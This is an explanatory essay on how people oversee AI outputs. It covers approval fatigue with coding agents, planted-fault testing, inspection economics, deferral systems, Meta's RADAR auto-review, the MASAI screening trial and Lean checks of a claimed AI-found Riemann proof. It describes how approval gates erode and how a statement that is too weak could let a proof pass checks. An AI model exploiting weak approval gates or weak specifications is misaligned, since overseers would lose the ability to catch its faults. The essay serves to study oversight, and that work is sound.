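The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation can erode the skill it depends on. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which includes watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Operators who no longer do the routine work get out of practice, yet they have to intervene in rare and difficult situations that take more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge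 concluded that operators need more training after automation than before.

Bainbridge's argument applies to experts who already have the skill, such as a network engineer who used to write scheduling rules and now only approves them. The "missing junior loop" of Catalini and colleagues concerns people who never acquire it. Evidence from programming is mostly anecdotal so far. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in that experiment suggests how many fewer faults reviewers might catch if they lost skill, but it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined.

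### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop judging them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, so they do push back when asked about what they want done.

A request to approve a command is harder to judge than a plan because it may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts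 per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for users to decide.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that each "always allow" permanently expands what an agent may do without asking. Users catch no faults in those actions because they are not asked to review them.

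Fatigue can also cause errors in software that learns from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool that treated repeated approval as a sign of growing trust would ask for permission less often and let through actions the user never meant to allow.

### Evidence of careful review

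Some reviewers check AI output rather than simply approving it. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers took longer and commented more after coding agents arrived, while bug reports stayed level. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of an AI reviewer's comments and pull requests took longer to close.

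*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in public GitHub projects. About 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person reviewed only about 16% of the total. Even if human reviewers caught 70% of the faults in the pull requests they reviewed, they would catch only about 11% of the faults across all the pull requests.

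Code written by people also often goes without human review. In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those from other people. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of comments on people's work.

Public projects probably enforce review less strictly than the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, which may explain much of the contrast. But none of these studies used planted faults, so they can't show what share the reviewers caught. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

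### Sixty outputs and a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they work, the order of the work matters. Suppose an engineer has 60 short configuration changes to check in a day, and 6 of them are faulty. The engineer catches 90% of the faults in the first 20 changes checked. The detection rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each check until it reaches 20%, where it stays. The 20 changes with the highest risk scores contain 5 of the 6 faults.

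| Plan | Checks | Average number of faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 60, riskiest last | 60 | 2.3 |
| All 60, in random order | 60 | 3.8 |
| Only the 20 riskiest | 20 | 4.5 |
| All 60, riskiest first | 60 | 5.0 |
| All 60, 20 a day for three days | 60 | 5.4 |

In random order, the faults are equally likely to come up early or late. The detection rate averages about 63% over the 60 checks, so an engineer catches about 3.8 of the 6 faults on average. Checking only the 20 riskiest takes a third of the work and catches 90% of the 5 faults among them, or 4.5. An engineer who then checks the other 40 has about a 50% chance of catching the sixth fault, which raises the average to 5.0.

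Extra checks therefore do harm only if they come before more important ones. Checks added afterwards still help a little. At eight minutes each, the last 40 checks take over five hours and catch half a fault on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage a fault can do and what else the engineer could do with the time.

Checking 20 changes a day catches the most faults if a night's rest fully restores the engineer's attention, but some changes wait two days longer. The result of checking only the 20 riskiest changes also depends on a good risk score. If those 20 contained only four faults, the engineer would catch 3.6, slightly fewer than by checking every change in random order.

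### Saving the expert for later

The engineer in this example can sort the whole day's work in advance. When outputs arrive one at a time, someone has to decide whether to use the expert's attention now or save it for a harder case. Software can make this choice through "learning to defer", in which a program learns when to let an AI decide and when to ask a person. Most such programs assume that the person is equally accurate all day, but FALCON, built by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, accounts for fatigue.

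FALCON assigns each new case to the expert or the AI based on the case itself and how many cases the expert has already handled. Only cases sent to the expert add to that workload. The simulated expert's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one of the paper's settings, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases and drops to about 73% after 60.

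The program learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It receives a reward for every correct decision, whether the AI or the expert makes it, and a penalty if the expert's total workload leaves a set range. Because sending a case to the expert makes the expert less accurate later, the program can learn to handle a moderately hard case itself early in a session.

The researchers tested FALCON on image classification and averaged its accuracy over different divisions of work between the AI and the expert. When the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%, FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.8 percentage points. When the expert's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases, the lead grew to 5 points. Both figures are for programs trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern.

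All the experts were simulated, even in the test that used the radiologists' real rate of decline. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the expert doesn't recover during a session. One difficult scheduling rule may tire an engineer more than ten simple ones, so an operator would need to measure its own reviewers' fatigue before relying on such a program.

### When experts disagree about what is a fault

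A detection rate is meaningful only if people agree on which outputs are faulty. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example that applies to any two reviewers. They judge the same 100 outputs. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts.

The reviewers agree on 90% of the outputs, but that is less impressive than it sounds. Each accepts 90 outputs, so they would agree on 82% by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

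*kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44*

The two reviewers each reject 10 outputs, but they agree on only 5. If one reviewer's verdicts were treated as the truth, the other would have detected 50% of the faulty outputs.

Medical experts disagree often enough that researchers have to plan for it. One image collection used to test FALCON contains slides labelled by three pathologists, and FALCON's developers treated the majority vote as the correct answer. The original test set kept only images on which all three agreed. Excluding disputed images makes scoring easier, but a detection rate measured on clear cases probably overstates how well people do on disputed ones.

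Some disagreements come from a lack of time. One scientist judging criticisms of published papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) thought that an AI reviewer had correctly spotted a missing check, but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. Other disagreements come from rules missing from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes a function that divides insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days. The code looks sensible and is wrong only if the insurer's convention is to count the actual days in the year. A written specification would settle the matter, but adding reviewers who don't know the convention would not.

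### Measuring a gate with planted faults

An operator can measure its detection rate by planting faults in some sound outputs, mixing these outputs into the normal queue, and calculating the share of planted faults that reviewers stop. Someone has to keep a list of the planted outputs and withdraw any approved ones before they take effect. Anthropic avoided the risk of a planted fault taking effect by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command.

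Without planted faults, there may be too few known faults to measure reviewers' detection rate. Jarmak imagines 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective outputs, so one miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 outputs of each kind, one miss would change it by 2.5 points.

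Such a sample contains a far higher share of faults than the real queue, so the operator has to reweight any figure that depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of defective outputs, 20% of borderline ones and 5% of routine ones. About 74% of the rejected outputs would be defective in the sample of 120, but only about 21% in the full set of 1,000.

Reweighting doesn't correct for reviewers being more alert when faults are common. A realistic test therefore has to spread its planted faults thinly, which takes time. If one in 50 outputs has a planted fault, an engineer who checks 16 outputs a day will need about 125 working days to see 40 planted faults. If the engineer catches 28, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%.

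The operator can then estimate how many real faults got through. If reviewers stopped 14 real faults in the same period and their detection rate was 70%, there were probably about 20 in total, of which 6 reached the live system. This works only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports experiments in which AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted faults, depending on the model and on how much the fault depended on specialist knowledge. A test of textbook mistakes would probably overstate the detection rate of human reviewers too. A network operator could include a fault like the one in the "cell-edge" rule, whose weakness didn't show in its code.

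Planting faults may also make reviewers more alert, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for rare-target misses. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, readers detected no more when extra cases were planted than when two people read each image. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but they would need twice the expert time. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because experts often find the same faults hard to see.

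## Which outputs are worth an expert's time?

An operator that has measured how often its reviewers catch errors can work out whether a check is worth its cost. The same engineer, working equally well, may save thousands of dollars by checking one kind of output and waste money by checking another.

### The break-even rule

A check prevents a loss only if the output is faulty and the expert notices. Let *p* be the chance that the output is faulty, *d* the detection rate and *L* the loss the operator avoids by stopping a faulty output. On average, a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*.

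The operator pays for the expert's time, *c*, and loses *D* while the output waits. The expert may also reject a good output by mistake. If this happens to a share *f* of good outputs, each worth *G*, it costs (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* per check. A check therefore pays when

*p × d × L > c + D + (1 − p) × f × G*

Suppose that 2% of outputs are faulty, the expert stops 70% of the faulty ones and a check costs $100 of the expert's time:

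| Loss avoided per fault stopped | Cost of delay | Wrongly rejected good outputs | Average saving | Average cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50 | None | $280 | $150 | Yes |
| $5,000 | $50 | None | $70 | $150 | No |
| $20,000 | $200 | None | $280 | $300 | No |
| $20,000 | $50 | 5%, worth $3,000 each | $280 | $297 | No |

If the delay costs $50 and the expert never rejects a correct output, the check breaks even when a fault would cause a loss of about $10,700. In the third row, the fault is as likely and as harmful as before, but a costly delay reverses the first result. An overcautious expert has nearly the same effect in the last row.

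*L* is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It covers only the damage that the check prevents, so a reliable alarm makes it smaller. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, points out that the largest part of a manufacturer's loss is damage to its reputation, which is hard to quantify.

An average fault rate can also obscure which outputs are worth checking. Suppose that a fault costs $5,000 and a risk score divides 100 outputs into 10 with an 11% chance of a fault and 90 with a 1% chance. The average is still 2%, so checking all 100 loses $8,000, and without the score the operator would do best to check none. Checking only the 10 risky ones gains $2,350, because each check costs $150 and saves $385 on average.

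If experts are fully booked, each check also prevents them from doing another one. Wang and Rachev's price of a place in the queue accounts for this. A simpler method is to rank checks by how much money they save per hour. An engineer with two hours left could do one long audit that saves $900 or four half-hour checks that save $300 each. The audit saves more than any single short check, but the four short checks together save $1,200.

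### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers had to choose what to inspect long before machines wrote code. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, gave them a rule for this choice in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule for a factory that buys parts.

Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and *k* the cost of finding a replacement part. If the factory inspects every part, it spends *k*₁ + *p* × *k* per part on average. If it inspects none, it spends *p* × (*k*₂ + *k*). The replacement cost appears in both, so inspecting everything is cheaper when

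*p > k₁ ÷ k₂*

Below that fault rate, inspecting nothing is cheaper. Inspecting half the parts would cost halfway between inspecting all of them and inspecting none, so it can't be the cheapest plan unless all plans cost the same.

The rule assumes that the factory deals with one kind of part, tests every finished product before shipping it, and has spare parts available. It also assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail its test and that a good part never does. In terms of the break-even rule, inspection is perfect and causes no delay.

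Deming's *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book, describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Each test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit in an assembled set cost 100 times as much, so testing would have saved money if more than one circuit in 100 was defective. The actual rate was one or two in 10,000. The tests wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 for a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of the set's manufacturing cost.

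In another of Deming's examples, checking a transaction costs 25 cents and correcting an error later costs $500. The threshold is one error in 2,000 transactions and the actual rate is one in 1,000, so the rule is to check them all. But Deming notes that a person checking such work may find only half the errors, or two thirds at best. If the checker finds half, each check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = 25 cents, which is what it costs. Following a rule that assumes perfect inspection can therefore lead to human checks that save no money overall.

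For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the same calculation separately and let a machine compare the results. If each makes one error in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case in a million, and even then they will rarely get the same wrong answer.

The least realistic assumption for machine-made designs is that a final test exposes every bad part. A faulty scheduling rule can pass its tests and reach the live network, like the "cell-edge" rule that Elkael and colleagues tried. The missed fault then harms users, and that damage may be much greater than the cost of a repair.

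Small risks also add up when many unchecked outputs end up in one product. Deming imagines a car boot with 70 welded joints, where the welder fails once in 2,100 joints. That is excellent welding, but about one boot in 30 leaks. A software release made of 70 machine-written changes would be just as likely to contain a fault if each change had the same risk. Each fault would also take more work to fix, because engineers would first have to find out which of the 70 changes caused it.

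### When the fault rate changes

Deming's rule requires a stable fault rate, because an operator that doesn't know *p* can't tell whether *p* is above or below the threshold. According to SPC for Excel, even a factory that decides against inspection should therefore keep inspecting enough parts to know that its supplier's quality is steady.

If the rate jumps back and forth across the threshold, sampling can be cheaper than either extreme. Suppose a pipeline delivers 200 outputs a week. Normally 1% are faulty, but in one week out of ten something goes wrong and 20% are. A fault costs $5,000, the engineer stops 70% of faulty outputs, and a check costs $150 including delay. These are the average results compared with checking nothing:

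| Plan | Gain or loss per week |
|---|---|
| Check all 200 | −$9,700 |
| Check 10 at random, and all the others if the engineer finds a fault | +$6,300 |
| Know which weeks are bad and check everything in those weeks | +$11,000 |

The average fault rate is 2.9%, below the break-even rate of 4.3%, so an operator that looked only at the average would check nothing. The sample of 10 reveals a fault in about 78% of bad weeks, but it also causes a false alarm in about 7% of normal weeks, when the engineer happens to find one of the usual few faults. The calculation leaves out the short time that the other 190 outputs spend waiting for the sample's result.

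A sample is much less useful for finding faults that are always rare. In an example on Michel Baudin's blog, a supplier that has delivered three defective parts in a million sends a batch of 1,000, which has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. If inspectors check 510 parts and find nothing wrong, the chance that the rest are free of defects rises only to 99.8%.

But one defect from such a supplier would be strong evidence that its process had changed. The blog recommends reporting the problem to the supplier and inspecting everything until quality recovers. An operator could similarly check more of its design pipeline's outputs after installing a new language model or finding a fault in a previously reliable type of rule.

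### Ruinous losses, shared flaws and lessons

The break-even rule compares averages, which is reasonable when losses are small enough to even out over time. Suppose a firm uses 20,000 outputs a year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. A check that stops 70% of faults saves an average of $70 per output and costs $150, so under the rule the firm would skip it. But checking every output would cut the firm's chance of at least one such loss in a given year from 18% to about 6%.

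A large bank could absorb the loss and might follow the rule. The loss would bankrupt a firm with only $10 million, so it could make sense for that firm to pay $3 million a year for the checks. An automatic limit on losses, like the one Knight Capital hadn't connected, would probably be cheaper. Such a limit can't reverse a death or the publication of private records, and an operator can easily put too low a price on these harms.

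The rule also applies to each output separately, although a machine can repeat one flaw many times. Suppose a pipeline produces 500 configurations from one template, and the template has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a $500 loss for each configuration. Checking one configuration saves an average of only $7 if the check affects that configuration alone. But an expert who finds the flaw in one configuration can stop all 500, so the first check saves an average of $3,500. The operator should have someone check the template, or one configuration made from it, and leave the others unchecked.

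Finding a fault also helps engineers improve the pipeline. If a $150 check leads to a better instruction for the language model and prevents ten similar faults next month, it saves much more than the loss from one output. Even a check that finds nothing provides some information, because an operator that never checks outputs with low risk scores can't tell whether those scores are still accurate. The operator should therefore check a few of these outputs at random, even if each check fails the break-even test.

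### Letting a model abstain

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, often so that a person can take over. C. K. Chow worked out the best confidence threshold in 1957 and 1970 while studying machines that recognise printed characters.

Suppose the model's answer is correct with probability *q*, a wrong answer costs *L*, and passing the case to someone else costs *r*. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. Under Chow's rule, the model should therefore abstain when

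*q < 1 − r ÷ L*

If referring an output to an expert costs $150 and an error costs $5,000, the model should refer outputs when its confidence is below 97%. This assumes the expert is always right. If the expert corrects only 70% of errors, the threshold falls to about 96%, because a referral is worth less.

The confidence figures also have to be accurate. If a model assigns 98% confidence to answers that are right only 90% of the time, the system accepts them unchecked, even though a check would cost $150 and save $350 on average.

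Chow's rule depends only on how likely the model is to be wrong, but some cases are hard for the expert too. If the model misreads 30% of blurred images and the expert misreads 35%, referring them to the expert increases errors. The expert's time is better spent on images where the model errs 10% of the time and the expert 1%. Learning to defer, the approach behind the fatigue-aware program FALCON, also accounts for the expert's likely errors.

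Experts also have limited time, and each is better at some cases than others. DeCCaF, a method that Alves, Leitão and colleagues published in 2024, accounts for both. It uses past decisions to estimate how likely each expert is to err on a given kind of case, and it needs only one expert's decision per case, which is what most firms have on record. A solver then assigns a batch of cases to the model and the experts to minimize the total expected loss from errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

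Assigning a batch of cases together can greatly reduce the cost of errors compared with assigning each case as it arrives. Suppose two fraud analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one more case. The expected cost of errors on the first case is $100 with Ana and $120 with Ben. On the second, it is $50 with Ana and $400 with Ben. Software that gives each case to the best available analyst as it arrives sends the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for a total expected cost of $500. Swapping the assignments reduces the total to $170.

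In tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The software can plan only after a batch has built up, which adds delay, and it needs enough records of each analyst's past decisions.

### "Fail Fast, or Ask"

A model that reasons step by step before answering tends to write more when a problem is difficult. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used the length of the reasoning as a risk score. Their system sent the questions with the longest reasoning to a human expert and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

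One study tested three models on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Qwen3 got 2.8% of the questions wrong. When the system referred the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to an expert, the error rate on the rest fell to about 1%. This implies that about a quarter of the model's answers to the referred questions were wrong, about nine times the rate in a random sample. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when the system referred 20% of questions. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve, because the length of its reasoning predicted its errors poorly. Operators therefore need to retest a risk score that works for one model before using it with another.

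The full "Fail Fast, or Ask" system puts a faster model in front of the reasoning model. Depending on its confidence, the faster model answers the question, passes it to the reasoning model or sends it straight to the expert. With Qwen3, average response time fell by about 38% when the fast model handled 60% of questions without the reasoning model. Accuracy, averaged over referral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 99% to 93%. The time saving was smaller than Zellinger and Thomson had expected because the questions that still reached the reasoning model were harder and took it longer.

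All these results assume an expert who answers instantly and never makes a mistake. If the expert got 30% of the referred questions wrong, the overall error rate with Qwen3 would be about 3.2%, higher than with no expert. Referral helps only if the expert gets fewer than about a quarter of those questions wrong. The researchers recommend choosing an expert who does well on the difficult questions, since accuracy on ordinary ones matters less.

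Time matters just as much. Qwen3 took about 126 seconds per question, and the fast model saved about 48 of those seconds. If 7.5% of questions went to an expert who spent ten minutes on each, the average would rise by 45 seconds, not counting any time in a queue.

### RADAR: automatic approval at Meta

Meta uses risk scores to decide which code changes need a human reviewer at all. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, RADAR, which stands for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed code change.)

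Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. The number of changes per developer rose by 51% in one year, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that growth. Changes submitted by people also became about twice as long. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell.

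RADAR first sorts changes by where they come from, because each source has its own conditions for automatic approval:

| Source of the change | Conditions specific to the source | Usual risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Program that makes fixed, predictable edits | People approve the program once, not each change | None |
| AI agent, trusted type of task | Clean 60-day record and a daily limit on changes | Safest 50% |
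| Other AI sources | People must approve the source for use with RADAR | Safest 20% |
| Employee | Suitable role and a place on an on-call team | Safest 5% |

For AI agents, Meta keeps a separate record for each "runbook", a prepared prompt for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reversed them. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

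Except for the fixed edits, every change must pass three further checks. Simple rules exclude sensitive code, including open-source code and code subject to financial reporting law. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and RADAR compares the score with the threshold. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. It must classify every part of the change as a safe type, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds even one warning sign, such as a logic error or a security weakness, the change goes to a person.

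Approved changes from AI agents take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. If an employee's change passes, the employee can use it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has effectively turned off the risk score for machine-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer, so it has one fewer safeguard.

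By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. If a person would have needed ten minutes to review each change that went into use, RADAR saved about 55,000 hours. Median review time was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also says the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", which is impossible. Houck interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

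RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one third the rate. But Meta had selected these changes for automatic review because they were low-risk, so the lower rates don't show that automatic review is as safe as human review.

The risk score alone could explain much of the difference. Meta describes a setting at which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if the same people reviewed them all. RADAR also selects changes by source, content and past record, which probably widens the gap further. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They say in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not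 have caught the faults. This is some evidence that skipping human review did little harm, though it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR now approves about 60% of eligible changes, and the paper reports no decline in safety, but it gives only combined incident rates. If the safest quarter caused 1 incident per 100,000 changes, the newly admitted quarter 5, and changes outside RADAR 150, the combined rate for the first two groups would be 3. That is one fiftieth of the rate outside RADAR, even though the newly admitted changes were five times as risky as the safest quarter. To decide whether to relax the threshold again, Meta would need the incident rate for the newly admitted changes alone.

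A randomised test would give a clearer answer. Meta could send a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers as well, then compare their outcomes with those of the other approved changes. With up to 25,000 changes a day, the test could detect fairly small differences.

### MASAI: a randomised test of risk scores

Swedish researchers ran such a trial, called MASAI, in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

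Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to the standard one. Because chance decided who went into which group, the groups had nearly the same underlying risk, and a difference in results can be attributed to the method. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what screening found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed later:

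| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

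With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers than in the standard group. The trial's most important measure is interval cancers, because they include cancers that the readers missed. These are cancers found after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

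The trial was designed to show that the new method would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore met this limit, but Gommers and colleagues couldn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

The AI both assigned readers by risk and showed radiologists where to look. The trial didn't test these functions separately, so the benefit can't be credited to risk-based assignment alone. Finding more cancers also doesn't always help patients, since some would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

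MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct experts to the cases where they are most useful. It doesn't justify leaving people out altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. RADAR removes the human reviewer from many code changes, based on weaker evidence. But a faulty code change is usually easier to reverse than a missed cancer, so Meta can reasonably accept more uncertainty.

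### Limiting or pricing submissions

Deciding which outputs an expert should review takes effort too, and scoring them by risk doesn't reduce the number that arrive. That number can keep growing where anyone can submit work, as with patent applications and scientific papers.

*Flow-by-Flow* calculates how much adding reviewers helps if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload gives them only 11.4. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before they fall behind.

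A limit on submissions slows that growth. In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge the papers, but a short note counts the same as a 100-page proof.

*Flow-by-Flow*'s congestion charge would instead depend on the work a submission is likely to cause. Software would estimate this from features it can count, so a patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references would cost more than one with three claims and ten pages. In the paper's simulation, the charge delays overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. The simulation uses assumed figures, and most of the advantage disappears if submitters adapt within about six years.

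Rewards, unlike charges, encourage poor submissions when submitting takes almost no effort. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in many other products, paid bug bounties to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. By his estimate, only about one report in 20 in 2025 described a real vulnerability. At that rate, if three people each spend half an hour on every report, finding one real flaw takes 30 hours of expert time.

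For someone who can generate a report in a minute, a 1% chance of a $500 reward for finding a flaw is worth $5. With a $20 deposit, returned if the flaw is real, that person would expect to lose about $15. A careful researcher with a 50% chance of being right would expect to gain $240. Ending the rewards also removes the incentive to send worthless reports, but it leaves careful researchers unpaid. A deposit would keep their reward, though it could deter people who can't afford to lose $20 or who have found a serious flaw and aren't sure they can prove it.

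## What can machines check in the expert's place?

Risk scores and submission limits reduce the number of outputs that reach an expert, but the expert still has to read each one that does. For some kinds of output, an exact checker can replace that reading, and people only have to specify what to check. The largest example so far is a mathematical proof.

### A proof with 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a "trivial" set whose positions mathematicians already knew. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

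Alpöge published the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and no comments. A prose version had grown to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

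An expert who read 200 lines an hour would need 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to get through the code once. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took about a day to establish that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

This was possible because a Lean proof consists of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. But a proof can pass the kernel without establishing what people think it does. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

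| Question | What could go wrong | What settled it for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | The code proves some other theorem | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Part of the proof is missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | The code redefines a term and makes the theorem easy | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
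| Is the checker sound? | The proof exploits a bug in the kernel | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

Only the first question needs a mathematician's judgement. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. The lines look right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This error is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may have an easy proof, just as an empty list satisfied the faulty specification for a sorting program.

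The Riemann proof avoided this danger because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described Mathlib's version 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Volunteers also reread the definitions behind it by hand and, according to Maier, confirmed that the statement correctly excludes the trivial zeros.

For the third question, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, so no definition hidden in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has no extra assumptions.

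The fourth question was serious because Lean has had a bug that let false proofs through. A second kernel is unlikely to have the same bug if different people wrote it in a different programming language. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. All of them worked from an export of the proof, a plain record of its steps that can't run code, so a malicious program in the original files couldn't have interfered.

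A few of the slowest extra checks were still running on the morning of 22 November. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

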